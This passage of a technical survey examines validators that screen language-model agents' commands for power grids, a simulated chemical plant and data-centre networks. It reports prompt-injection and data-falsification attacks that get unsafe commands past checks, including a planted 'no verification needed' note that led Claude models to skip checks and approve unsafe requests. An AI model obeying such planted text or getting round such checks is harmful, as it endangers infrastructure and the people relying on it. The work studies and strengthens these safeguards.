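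Software design can largely achieve complete mediation. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a similar layer for a transmission control room. The layer treats the language model's output as data and never runs it as code. Each action is checked against a list of permitted tools and a schema, and some tools also require a human operator's approval. However, software design cannot make the grid model exact, because that depends on the condition of the physical grid and the accuracy of its records.

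### Zero unsafe releases, and what the number means

Rafy tested the validator on a standard 14-bus grid in 1,000 trials with varying loads. The grid has no realistic line ratings, so Rafy set each line's rating to 35% above its normal flow or to 25 MW, whichever was higher. Half of the trials simulated an attack in which planted text manipulates the agent.

No language model took part. Rafy generated the proposed commands at random, with an 84% probability of an unsafe command under attack and 6% otherwise. The 421 unsafe commands in the 500 attacked trials therefore reflect the probability Rafy chose and do not show how easily an attacker can mislead a real agent.

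Rafy tested the same proposals in four setups. Direct execution carried out all 421 unsafe commands. Adding a schema check did not stop any of them, because they were all correctly formatted. A text filter searching for known signs of manipulation let 210 through. TwinGridShield released none of the unsafe commands and blocked no safe ones.

The two simpler checks failed because of how the test was designed. Rafy made all the malicious commands fit the schema, and only two of the four attack styles contained the words the filter looked for. A better filter might have caught more. But neither check would stop an unsafe command that came from an honest mistake.

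TwinGridShield's result also follows from the design, as Rafy acknowledges. The test labelled commands unsafe using the same model, state, ratings and limits that the validator used to refuse them. Zero unsafe releases therefore shows that the software applies its own rule correctly, which is worth testing, but it is not evidence of safety on a real grid.

The validator needed less than half a millisecond for 95% of its decisions. Of the 461 commands it refused across all trials, 330 would have overloaded a line and 66 would have cut off part of the network. The rest broke the limits on shedding load.

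### Wrong loads and wrong ratings

In a second test, Rafy judged the validator against a grid model that differed from the validator's own. Rafy either randomly raised or lowered the true load at each bus by up to a given percentage, or lowered all the true line ratings by that percentage. The validator kept using the original values. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the validator accepted.

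| Size of the error | Loads wrong at random | All ratings too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Random load errors do less harm than the rating errors because they partly cancel out. If one bus uses more power than the validator's estimate and its neighbour uses less, the flow on the line that supplies both may hardly change. The rating errors all overstate how much power the lines can carry. Real load errors could also all go in the same direction, for instance if a forecast missed a heatwave, and would then probably do more harm than in this test.

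The validator did not block any safe commands at any error level. Overestimated ratings could not cause false blocks, because a flow that exceeds an overestimated rating also exceeds the true one. Ratings that are too low would cause false blocks, but Rafy did not test them.

The figures leave out trials in which the grid was already unsafe before the command. With ratings 20% too high, this removed 159 of 1,000 trials. The exclusion makes sense for measuring decisions about commands, but it hides a practical danger, because in those trials the grid was overloaded while the validator's model showed it within limits.

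The 30% depends on how many commands come close to a limit, so it is not a reliable estimate of the typical error rate for validators. In the three-bus example, lowering the ratings from 80 to 64 MW changes the correct decision for a transfer of 75 MW but not for one of 50 or 100 MW.

### Limits that DC power flow leaves out

Even with correct loads and ratings, the DC approximation introduces errors. It ignores reactive power, which takes up part of a line's capacity. If the detour in the three-bus example carries 75 MW of active power and 35 megavars of reactive power, its total load is √(75² + 35²), or about 83 megavolt-amperes, which exceeds the line's limit of 80. The DC check calculates a load of only 75 and accepts the command.

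DC power flow also assumes normal voltages, so it cannot predict that a command will push a voltage out of range. *AC Assessment of DC Power Flow Screening for Data Center Hosting Capacity* (2026) studies the resulting mistakes in deciding where a grid can supply a new data centre. It counts an error when the DC calculation approves a load that exceeds the site's capacity under AC equations. To find the cause, it relaxes the limits on voltage, generator reactive power and total line loading, and checks which limits the load would break.

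The size of the DC error varies between grids. *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) compared DC predictions with full AC simulations for every possible line outage in three test grids. The errors were large on the biggest grid, which has 2,869 buses. A modified linear method that accounts for voltages came much closer to the AC results, so validators may have a third option besides the standard DC equations and a full AC calculation.

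Switching commands can cause a more serious problem because planners often choose which lines to open using DC equations and only then run an AC calculation to adjust the generators. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) reports cases in which the chosen network had no workable AC solution, however the generators were adjusted.

Checking commands with AC equations is feasible on small grids. Malik's validator did so because Grid2Op solves those equations anyway, but Malik's rule covered only line loading. An AC model also predicts voltages, but a validator can't catch unsafe ones unless someone sets a voltage limit.

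### Safe states with no safe path between them

Operators often need several commands to reach a better configuration, and the grid must stay within its limits after each one. *Network Topology Reconfiguration* (Morsy, Stiasny and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on a five-bus grid. A planner has found a cheaper way to run the grid, but the operator must redistribute generation and perform a switching operation in a substation to get there. The starting point and the target are both safe, but one line reaches 112% of its limit if the operator changes the generation first, and a different line reaches 105% if the operator switches first.

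A validator that checked only the final state would accept the plan and allow an overload along the way. Checking each command separately would correctly block the first step in either order, but the grid would then never reach the target. The solution is to move the generators to an intermediate setting that is safe both before and after the switching, switch, and then move them to their final setting. A validator that only accepts or refuses commands cannot find that intermediate setting, because finding it requires planning.

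Morsy and colleagues built a planner that uses DC equations to propose sequences and AC equations to check every intermediate state. If the AC check fails, the planner excludes that network or sequence and tries again. They tested it on ten grids with up to 1,354 buses. Without the AC check, the DC plan was impossible to carry out on two of the grids, and on another it cost more than leaving the grid alone.

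On the 118-bus grid, one of the two tested, the checked plan cut operating costs by 18.4%. The plan had 49 steps and took an hour to compute on a laptop, which is acceptable for a plan prepared in advance but too slow for an emergency. The planner also doesn't enforce the N-1 criterion at intermediate steps or model the brief disturbance that each switching operation causes.

TwinGridShield checks commands one at a time, and Rafy leaves attacker-designed sequences to future work. In the three-bus example, an attacker could get the direct line opened, which passes the check, and then wait for an ordinary fault on the detour.

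### Tests with real language models

How often real language models propose unsafe grid commands depends on the task and what the models can consult. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to help a simulated 118-bus grid through a safety shutoff, in which a utility switches off lines to avoid starting wildfires. The model could propose switching off up to three more lines. In half of the scenarios, the AC calculation for its proposal found no solution.

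The language model's failure rate fell below 10% after it was trained on solutions from a DC optimiser. A simple neural network trained on the same examples failed even less often, so the language model had no advantage on this measure. Chehade and Zhu also describe a staged check in which software discards proposals that break the format, use unavailable lines or fail the DC calculation. The software can also run an AC calculation to compare voltages. If no proposal remains, it does nothing. The episode from Liu and Tian shows that doing nothing also needs to be checked.

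Many published agents lack a complete check of this kind. One example is Grid-Agent, which proposes fixes for overloads and voltage problems. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) rates it as only partly verified because it tests its proposals but has no defined way to fail safely. Grid-Agent runs these tests in pandapower, a conventional power-flow program, which makes them stronger than tests in the language-model sandbox that Rafy says it uses.

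Benchmarks have begun to check agents' work independently of what the agents report. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), four language models searched a 39-bus grid for dangerous pairs of outages, and a hidden evaluator recalculated the physics. However, the agents received correct data about the grid, which is not guaranteed in a real control room.

### When the agent and the validator share false data

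*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tests what happens if the data are wrong. It simulates a 123-bus distribution feeder with 26 solar installations, whose owners ask permission to export more power. Exporting more power raises the voltage, which must stay below 1.05 per unit. The validator resembles TwinGridShield but uses AC equations and a standard statistical test for bad measurements.

In the simulated attack, an intruder falsifies the readings that the solar installations report. Few other instruments measure the same quantities, so the software that estimates the state of the feeder has little to check these readings against. Small, coordinated changes can shift the estimated voltages and still pass the statistical test. During the attack, the validator accepted 95% of unsafe requests, compared with 3% when the data were correct.

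Widening the voltage margin made the validator accept fewer unsafe requests under attack but refuse more safe ones in normal operation. With a margin of 0.5%, it still accepted 71% of unsafe requests and refused 51% of safe ones. With a margin of 1%, it accepted 22% of unsafe requests and refused every safe one. The margins blocked so many safe requests because Xia chose only requests that ended within about 1.5% of the limit. They would block far fewer requests that ended further from it.

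Xia's alternative uses customers' electricity meters, which the intruder does not control. The validator selects the four metered points where the command should raise the voltage most. It adds the predicted rise to the measured voltage at each point and refuses the command if any total exceeds the limit. For example, if the falsified data show a voltage of 1.035 and the command will add 0.010, the ordinary validator predicts 1.045 and accepts the command. If a meter shows 1.044, Xia's validator predicts 1.054 and refuses it.

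As a further check, the validator carries out a quarter or half of the command and compares the measured change with the prediction. Together, the two checks reduced the share of unsafe requests accepted to 3.1% but refused 22% of safe ones. Feeding the same meter readings into the state estimate worked less well, because the false readings outweighed them. With both methods tuned to block a similar share of safe requests, the estimate-based validator accepted 32% of unsafe ones and the direct check accepted 8%.

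Xia then designed attacks against the new validator and found a serious flaw. The model calculated the voltage rise from the output the installations reported. The intruder could make the remaining rise look small by reporting that they were already near full power, and 87% of unsafe requests got through. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the export limits the operator had set. The best remaining attack then got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 78% for the estimate-based method. Stronger attacks may exist, since the search covered only a fixed set of candidates.

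Errors in the operator's records were harder to catch. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase of the three-phase feeder, the ordinary validator accepted 42% of unsafe requests and Xia's accepted 12%. The meters provide a less independent check here because the operator uses the same records to tell which phase each meter measures.

Xia also put three of Anthropic's Claude models in the agent's place. They could read the meters but did not have to, and no validator checked their decisions. Xia expected them to be misled as the ordinary validator was, but they usually compared the estimate with the meters without being told to. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with falsified data caused a violation. Rafy's random source did much worse, though its task was different and it had no meters to consult.

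In safe cases, the models' caution led them to allow only 68 to 76% of the requested export, whereas Xia's validator allowed 96% when a simple script submitted the requests. Their caution was also easy to override. When Xia added a note that no verification was needed, the smallest model approved two unsafe requests without reading any meters, and the middle one approved an unsafe request after reading meters in the wrong places. Xia's validator blocked all three unsafe requests.

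In a final experiment, two of the models received the validator as a tool. One used it in 93% of cases and the other in all of them. Requiring the validator's approval did not reduce their violations, because nearly all the remaining ones came from commands it had wrongly accepted. For a script that never consulted the validator, the requirement prevented all 72 violations but also blocked every safe command, because none had approval.

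## Five ways of checking a language model's commands in a simulated chemical plant

The grid validators relied mainly on calculating power flows. A validator can also compare a command with written rules or have a second language model review it. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) compared these options on one simulated chemical plant. They ran agents based on four language models through 20 fault scenarios with five different checks, and counted how often the plant had to stop.

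### The plant and what the agent may do

In the hypothetical plant, a heated reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column separates the acetone from the leftover isopropanol. Vapour rises through the column while liquid runs down over ten trays. A condenser cools the vapour leaving the top, and the resulting liquid collects in a drum. One pump returns part of it to the top of the column as *reflux*, which keeps the trays from running dry, and another removes the rest as product. These two pumps and three others each have a spare.

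Eight conventional control loops hold the levels, temperatures and pressures at their set points. Eleven protective functions override these loops when a quantity crosses a limit, for example by shutting off the heating, and six of the eleven also stop the plant. The protective functions read the true state of the simulated plant, so sensor faults don't affect them. Vyas and Mercangöz chose the limits for the benchmark rather than deriving them from a formal hazard study, so the functions have no safety rating.

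The agent works above the control loops. It can change a loop's set point within a fixed range, change the feed rate, start a spare pump, request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. A plan may contain up to three commands. The agent cannot retune a controller, move a valve directly, change a protective limit, or switch off a protective function. Any active protective function overrides the agent's commands.

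Before the agent proposes anything, a statistical monitor detects that the plant is behaving abnormally, and a diagnosis step ranks the possible faults. A simple rule-based diagnosis ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, and OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano did so in 15. Both always ranked a true fault in the top three. The checks therefore had to handle some plans based on a wrong diagnosis.

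Ten of the 20 scenarios have a single fault, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a biased pressure sensor, and the other ten combine two or three. Without an agent, the plant stops in 18 of the 20. In those 18, the faults last until at least ten minutes after the plant would have stopped, so an agent cannot succeed just by waiting.

### A failed reflux pump under each check

In one scenario, the reflux pump fails. If nobody intervenes, a protective function stops the plant 6.9 minutes later because too little liquid is left in the column. The right command is to start the spare pump. Lowering the temperature set point at the top of the column is a plausible but useless alternative, because the control loop would respond with a signal for more reflux, which the stopped pump cannot deliver. The five checks' rules lead to different decisions on these two commands.

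Every proposed command first goes through an *executability check*, which tests only whether it is well formed. Both commands pass. The baseline configuration has no other check, so the plant carries out whichever command the agent proposes first.

The *language-model judge* is a second call to the same model. It receives the proposal, the plant's readings and the diagnosis, and assesses whether the plan addresses the suspected fault, moves the controls in the right direction, stays away from protective limits and is proportionate. It should approve the spare pump. It doesn't simulate anything, so whether it rejects the new set point depends on whether it infers that a stopped pump cannot supply more reflux.

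The *digital twin* copies the plant's current state, including active faults, and simulates the next 30 minutes both with the proposed plan and with no action. It looks for a plan that returns the plant to normal for at least two minutes without crossing a protective limit or setting off new high-priority alarms. If no plan does, it selects the one with the best predicted outcome, as long as that is better than no action, and schedules another decision ten minutes later. Plans that avoid a stop rank highest, followed by those that delay it longest. The spare pump should pass this check, but the twin would not release the new set point because the plant would stop just as it would with no action.

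The fourth configuration uses *ADMIT* (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions), a set of rules from Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*. The agent has to submit a structured record with its plan, and software checks the record at four gates:

- **T0, integrity:** the record is complete and its references are valid.
- **T1, evidence:** the evidence it cites appears in a trusted log of measurements, alarms and pump states. The agent's own diagnosis doesn't count as evidence.
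- **T2, hazard:** the record identifies the relevant hazard, here the falling liquid level in the column.
- **T3, permission:** the agent has the authority for this command in the plant's present operating mode, has followed the required procedure and, for some commands, has a recovery plan.

The command for the spare pump passes if the record is in order. The command for the useless set point can also pass, because the four gates do not predict what a command will do.

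The fifth configuration adds gate *T4*, which simulates 30 minutes with and without the plan. For a quantity s with an upper limit L, it computes a margin

```
margin = (L − s) / (L − normal value of s)
```

which is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. T4 rejects a plan if the simulation crosses a protective limit, or if the smallest margin falls more than 0.2 below the smallest margin with no action. For example, the column's normal pressure is 1.0 bar and its limit is 1.35. If the pressure would peak at 1.07 bar with no action and at 1.175 bar with the plan, the margins are 0.8 and 0.5, and T4 rejects the plan. It would also reject the useless set point in the pump scenario, because the column would still run dry.

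The agent gets up to four attempts per decision, with feedback after each refusal. If all four fail, the judge and both ADMIT configurations leave the plant's settings unchanged, but the digital twin can still release the best plan so far, even if it only postpones a stop. T4 always refuses such plans. The experiment therefore compares combinations of check, feedback and fallback rather than the checks alone. The ADMIT configurations also used a language model to draft the initial plan, and the others may not have.

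### Plant stops and recovered losses

Vyas and Mercangöz ran two series of tests. In the *repeated* series, GPT-5 nano could issue new commands every five minutes while a fault persisted. In the *event-driven* series, each model made one decision per fault and another only if a new high-priority alarm appeared or another pump failed. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios, then the loss recovered, in thousands of dollars, compared with having no agent. The numbers in the model names are sizes in billions of parameters.

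| Model | Executability only | Judge | Digital twin | ADMIT T0–T3 | ADMIT T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 9 / 179 | 11 / 135 | 5 / 260 | 5 / 259 | 6 / 237 |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 / 233 | 6 / 245 | 7 / 232 | 5 / 265 | 7 / 237 |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 / 235 | 7 / 235 | 7 / 234 | 8 / 209 | 7 / 238 |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 / 235 | 7 / 235 | 7 / 234 | 7 / 235 | 7 / 238 |
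| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 / 109 | 15 / 70 | 12 / 131 | 7 / 235 | 9 / 197 |

The paper's main claim is that validated agents using GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B reduced the number of stops from 18 to between 5 and 8. This range covers only the event-driven series, where the same three models had 7 stops each without validation, so the agents account for nearly all of the improvement. Of the 12 combinations of these models with a check, two had fewer stops than the same model without a check, nine had the same number and one had more.

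The checks could help only a little, because most of the configurations failed in the same seven of the 18 scenarios. Four of these involve a loss of condenser cooling, and three involve a leak from the reflux drum. A model that recovers the other 11 scenarios still has 7 stops.

Validation made a bigger difference in the repeated series, where the digital twin and ADMIT T0–T3 each cut the stops from 9 to 5. This may be because an agent that acts more often has more chances to do harm. But the two series also used different diagnosis methods and feedback, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of repeated decisions.

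The dollar figures give little information beyond the number of stops. The total loss without agents was about $399,000, and 90% of it came from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop. The simulator also counts an episode as a stop if it fails to solve its equations, even though no protective function has acted.

### Why the smallest model improved

Llama 3.2 3B had 13 stops without validation and 7 with ADMIT T0–T3, the largest improvement in the study. Some of this improvement seems to have come from the agent acting when it otherwise would not, rather than from the gates blocking harmful plans. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the agent did nothing without validation, but with ADMIT T0–T3 it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes.

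A check that only refuses commands cannot make an idle agent act, so the improvement in these four scenarios must have come from another part of the setup, such as the initial plan, the structured record or the feedback after a refusal. Vyas and Mercangöz think it plausible that the record and feedback guided the model towards a usable command, but note that the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the gates.

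A rule that starts the spare whenever a pump fails would presumably recover the same four scenarios without a language model, but the benchmark has no rule-based controller for comparison. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, advises against using a language model when existing rules already cover the problem, the range of possible faults is narrow, or the plant needs a response within milliseconds.

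The ADMIT results also warrant caution because Vyas and Mercangöz helped write the framework, and because the rules they prepared for this plant included its 20 test scenarios. The gates may do less well on faults their designers had not seen beforehand.

### Harmful commands and the language-model judge

The drum-leak scenario shows how checking a command's consequences can help keep the plant running. In the repeated series, the unvalidated agent lowered the drum's level set point during the leak. The command was executable, but it made the control loop draw off more liquid. The plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes with no agent. The digital twin instead selected a lower feed rate and a higher temperature set point at the top of the column. This reduced the demand for reflux and kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

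In another scenario, the valve that releases hydrogen from the reactor gradually lost capacity. The agent responded by repeatedly cutting the feed rate and changing the pressure set point. These actions eventually emptied the reflux drum, in a different part of the plant, after the original fault had ended. The run with the judge ended the same way, nine minutes later.

The judge increased the number of stops in the repeated series from 9 to 11 for GPT-5 nano and from 13 to 15 for Llama. It approved some plans that led to a stop and refused others that could have helped. In the event-driven series, it reduced GPT-5 nano's stops by one and made no difference for the two mid-sized models. A judge based on the same model as the agent is likely to share its misunderstandings and might well approve its mistakes. In a separate test on six scenarios that had gone badly, GPT-5 nano and the larger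 GPT-5 mini sometimes kept proposing more reflux while the drum was draining, even when their instructions described the control loops and the liquid levels.

Model scores can support a firmer guarantee if researchers first calibrate them on cases with known answers. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo, a robot planner that keeps every action whose score exceeds a calibrated threshold. The robot acts only if a single action remains, and otherwise asks for help. Under the method's statistical assumptions, the user can choose the probability that the correct action is among those kept. In a chemical plant, calibration would require examples of faults with known remedies, and someone would have to answer requests for help in time.

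### Refusals and their cost

Doing nothing leads to a stop in 18 of the 20 scenarios, so refusing a useful command is harmful in this benchmark. In normal operation, refusing a command may do little harm, since a healthy plant usually keeps running if the agent does nothing. Every scenario begins with a fault, so the results don't show how well the checks prevent unnecessary interventions.

In the repeated series, the digital twin accepted the agent's first proposal in only 3% of decisions. It rejected plans mostly because they did not return the plant fully to normal within 30 minutes, or because it predicted a stop. Without its rule for releasing the best partial remedy, it would probably have made no change to the plant in many cases where it helped.

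The ADMIT gates more often refused a plan because of errors in its record. These were typically missing or misordered procedure steps, or evidence that did not appear in the trusted log. A clerical mistake can therefore block a good command. In the event-driven series, the agent could correct the record and resubmit the same command, which reduces this risk but requires another attempt.

Misra and colleagues designed ADMIT to evaluate proposed actions offline. They treat "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid responses when the evidence is poor or the agent lacks authority, and they do not let a good result at one gate make up for a failure at another. These rules suit a test of whether an agent respects its limits, but in a running plant each refusal takes time, and an escalation helps only if an operator is available.

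The gates also failed to block eight of 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals in an offline test by Vyas and Mercangöz, who wrote one for each scenario. The gates blocked the other 12: four that would have bypassed a protective function, six for drastic measures without the required evidence, and two that skipped steps in a procedure.

### Decision time

Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the agent and the validator worked, so delays in reaching a decision did not affect the plant. The table gives the average time per decision in seconds.

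| Model | Executability only | Judge | Digital twin | ADMIT T0–T3 | ADMIT T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 21 | 29 | 167 | 42 | 143 |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 8 | 20 | 118 | 28 | 99 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66 | 96 | 336 | 219 | 398 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 66 | 405 | 196 | 361 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 138 | 164 | 109 | 90 | 191 |

After the reflux pump fails, the plant has 6.9 minutes (414 seconds) before it stops. Mistral 7B with the digital twin takes an average of 405 seconds to make a decision, which would leave nine seconds even if it began at the moment of the failure. In a separate test, the monitor needed up to two minutes to confirm this fault. A real plant would also keep changing during the decision, so the twin's starting state would be out of date by the time it released a command.

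In nine of the 18 scenarios that end in a stop, the stop comes within 15 minutes of the first fault, so slow checks are least useful there. In the other nine, it comes more than 36 minutes after the first fault. That leaves time for a simulation, but a 30-minute prediction made right after the fault would end before the stop, so doing nothing could look safer than it is.

All 100 event-driven runs with GPT-5 nano cost $1.58 in fees to OpenAI, excluding the hardware and electricity for the simulations. This model's decisions with the digital twin took 147 minutes, of which simulation took 117, so a faster simulator would save more time than a faster language model. The other three models ran on the researchers' own graphics card and would be faster on better hardware.

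### Four faults that no single command could fix

The agent may be unable to fix some faults, whichever check it uses. Vyas and Mercangöz searched for the best single command in each scenario, using the simulator to predict the results. Their candidates were starting a spare pump, changing the feed rate, releasing gas from the reactor, emergency cooling, and changing the temperature set points at the top or bottom of the column. In the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, none of these kept the plant within its limits, and the result was a recommendation to escalate.

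The search did not cover combinations of commands, which might still work, since the agent can issue three at once and revise its plan later. If nothing works, the best option is an orderly shutdown, but the agent has no command for one, and the benchmark does not reward shutting down early to avoid damage.

### Evidence from repeated runs and other plants

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination of model, check and scenario only once, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, tested two small OpenAI models ten times per fault on a simulated reactor, with a simulation check and up to five retries. When a cooling valve stuck almost closed, GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable set of commands in all ten runs, but GPT-4o-mini did so in only four, so a single run of the weaker model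 could have suggested either success or failure.

Across three faults, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the fallback took over, even if the plant kept running, so these figures cannot be compared with the plant stops in *OperAItor*. Feedback did not correct any of GPT-4o-mini's failed attempts with the stuck valve. On a second simulated plant, which mixes liquids, this model's only wrong equipment commands were unnecessary ones, and it never left out a command the plant needed. A validator can block an unnecessary command, but it had nothing to block when Llama failed to act in *OperAItor*.

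All the models in these two studies are small, and stronger ones may make better proposals. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) tested a model on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a whole chemical plant. Software checked every proposed action against operating limits and simulated the effects of set-point changes and reconfigurations. In the most demanding scenario, changing only the model's reasoning effort changed the outcome. Vyas and Mercangöz ran GPT-5 nano at low reasoning effort, so their results may understate what even this model can do.

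The digital twin in *OperAItor*, on the other hand, was unrealistically accurate. It copied the plant exactly and included the active faults even when the diagnosis was wrong. A real twin would have errors, and such errors led to false acceptances in the grid experiments. As Vyas and colleagues point out, it could also test a command only under faults that engineers have already modelled. This makes it less useful for unfamiliar faults, which are the main reason to consider a language model.

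Some designs try to allow for such errors. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) simulates every controller change proposed by a language model before it reaches the machine. The change must respect all limits, must not worsen control quality, and must still work if the simulation is somewhat wrong. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) also uses a copy of the plant to check commands, and reports weaknesses in its check for disturbances that have only just begun and for product specifications that lie exactly on a limit.

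Checks that do not simulate the plant avoid errors in modelling its dynamics but still depend on accurate engineering records. Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, bases validation on the plant's piping and instrumentation diagrams. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend checks of this kind for choosing between operating modes, because they take almost no time and allow many retries. They recommend simulation for set points, because a permitted temperature may be unreachable when the cooling is already at its maximum. Many real faults call for a change of mode followed by new set points, and for these the tutorial recommends using both checks in sequence.

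## Several applications changing one data-centre network

Two commands can each pass validation and still be unsafe together. A large data-centre network takes commands at the same time from many programs written by different teams. One program upgrades the switches' software, another shuts down faulty links, and a third distributes traffic. A large provider's network can undergo thousands of configuration changes a day, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *A Reliable Network Management Workflow System at Scale*.

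Suppose a north link and a south link join two halves of a network, and the safety rule requires at least one of them to be up. An upgrade program prepares to take the north link down to install new software, while an energy-saving program prepares to switch off the south link because traffic is low. Each program simulates only its own command, finds that the other link would still be up, and goes ahead. Both links are then down, and the two halves can no longer communicate.

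Both simulations were correct. In the notation used earlier, f(x, a) and f(x, b) are both in the safe set S, but f(f(x, a), b), the state after both commands, is not. Adding a third link would not solve the problem, because a third program could take that one down too.

### Statesman's three states

Microsoft built a system called Statesman to prevent failures in its Azure cloud when several applications change the same network. *A Network-State Management Service* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which two switches connect a group of server racks to the rest of a data centre. One application takes a switch down to upgrade it while another application shuts down the second switch, which is corrupting data, and the racks lose their connection.

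Applications could coordinate with each other directly, but each would have to understand the changes all the others intend, and engineers would have to retest them whenever one changed. With Statesman, the applications need not know about each other, and none of them sends commands to the equipment. Statesman instead keeps three versions of the network's state:

- The **observed state** is the latest measured state of the network.
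- A **proposed state** contains the changes that one application wants.
- The **target state** combines all the changes accepted so far. A component called the updater compares it with the observed state and sends the necessary commands to the switches.

A *checker* merges the proposals into the target state one at a time:

1. It removes any change that the network cannot currently carry out, such as a new address for a link that is down for maintenance.
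2. It looks for conflicts with changes already in the target state. Depending on the configuration, either the newer proposal wins or the application holding a lock does.
3. It applies the target state and the new proposal together to a graph of the observed network, and tests the result against rules for the whole network.
4. It adds the proposal to the target state if the graph passes. Otherwise it refuses the proposal and records the reason.

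If the checker accepts the upgrade in the two-link example, the target state has the north link down, while the observed state still shows both links up. When the checker adds the energy-saving proposal, both links are down in the graph, so the checker rejects the proposal.

To find conflicts, the checker must also account for how settings depend on each other. For example, a switch cannot carry traffic while its software is being replaced. An application that routes traffic through the switch and one that upgrades it change different settings, so comparing the settings' names would not reveal the conflict. Statesman works out these dependencies and reports to each application which settings it can currently change.

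### Connectivity, capacity and a slower upgrade

Statesman enforced two rules. The first was that every rack in a data centre had to stay connected to every other rack and to the data centre's border routers. The second was that 99% of rack pairs had to keep at least half the capacity they have when all links work.

In a large data centre, the 1% exception can cover every pair that includes a given rack. With 400 racks, those pairs make up only 0.5% of the total. The capacity rule would therefore let that rack fall below half its capacity, and only the connectivity rule would keep it connected. Neither rule covers how the switches route traffic, so a network can pass the check and still lose data because of a routing error.

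Sun and colleagues describe an upgrade of 40 switches in ten groups of four. The upgrade application kept requesting to take down another switch until Statesman, which normally allowed two per group at a time, rejected the request. Before the upgrade reached the fourth group, another application shut down a faulty link between one rack and switch 1 in that group, leaving the rack with three of its four links. Taking down switches 3 and 4 together would have left the rack with a quarter of its capacity. Statesman still allowed switches 1 and 2 to go down together, because the rack had already lost its link to switch 1, but then allowed only one at a time. The upgrade slowed even though neither application had information about the other.

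### Locks and refusals

Within a data centre, accepting the newer of two conflicting proposals was usually good enough, because two applications rarely tried to change the same setting. Between data centres, Microsoft used locks with two priorities. The traffic application normally holds a low-priority lock on each border router. To upgrade a router, the upgrade application takes the high-priority lock. The traffic application can then no longer get its own lock, so it moves traffic to other routers. Once the load has dropped to zero, the upgrade application proposes the new software, and it releases the lock when the upgrade is complete.

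Locks on individual devices would not protect the two links, because each program would lock a different device. The test on the merged state is still necessary.

After a refusal, an application has to read the reason, recheck the observed state and submit a new proposal. Its control loop should therefore run over minutes rather than seconds. Statesman does not look for a compromise, so it may refuse a proposal even if another arrangement would satisfy every application. Sun and colleagues report that this was uncommon.

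At the time of the paper, Statesman managed 1.5 million state variables in ten data centres, with two applications in production and a third in testing. One round of checking took between 0.5 and 7.6 seconds in most data centres. In the most complex one, 99% of rounds took 11.2 seconds or less. In a timed shutdown of a faulty link, the check took 0.28% of the total time and carrying out the command on the switch took 57.7%.

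Manual changes could still bypass the checker. In one case, operators reset a switch to its factory software by hand, and Statesman automatically upgraded it again because the target state still contained the newer version. The upgrade was useful here, but Statesman would also have reversed a deliberate change.

### When a check goes stale

A joint check requires that every proposal go through one decision process, that this process use the current state, including accepted changes still in progress, and that it commit each change before judging the next. Two copies of a correct validator can fail if they run at the same time:

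| Step | Check of the upgrade | Check of the energy saving | Links up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads that both links are up | Reads that both links are up | both |
| 2 | South link would remain: accept | North link would remain: accept | both |
| 3 | Takes the north link down | – | south |
| 4 | – | Takes the south link down | none |

Database researchers call this *write skew*. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives the example of two agents that spend from a shared $100,000 budget at the same moment. Each stays within the rules, but together they exceed the budget. Write skew is easy to miss because the two commands change different things, even though each command's check relied on something the other command changed.

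One remedy is to lock everything a check reads until its command takes effect. Another is to number the versions of the state and accept a command only if the number has not changed since its check. If both checks read version 7 and the upgrade creates version 8, the validator has to repeat the energy-saving check, which now fails.

Version numbers can also cause false blocks, because they change even when someone only edits a link's label. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. An audit update and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version, but only the failed validation makes promotion unsafe. Rechecking the condition itself just before the command takes effect distinguishes the two cases, but only if someone has listed every condition that matters.

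A check whose result had gone out of date contributed to a large outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the company updates the records that translate a service's name into network addresses. One program produces plans for these records, and three others carry them out independently. Each of these three programs checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

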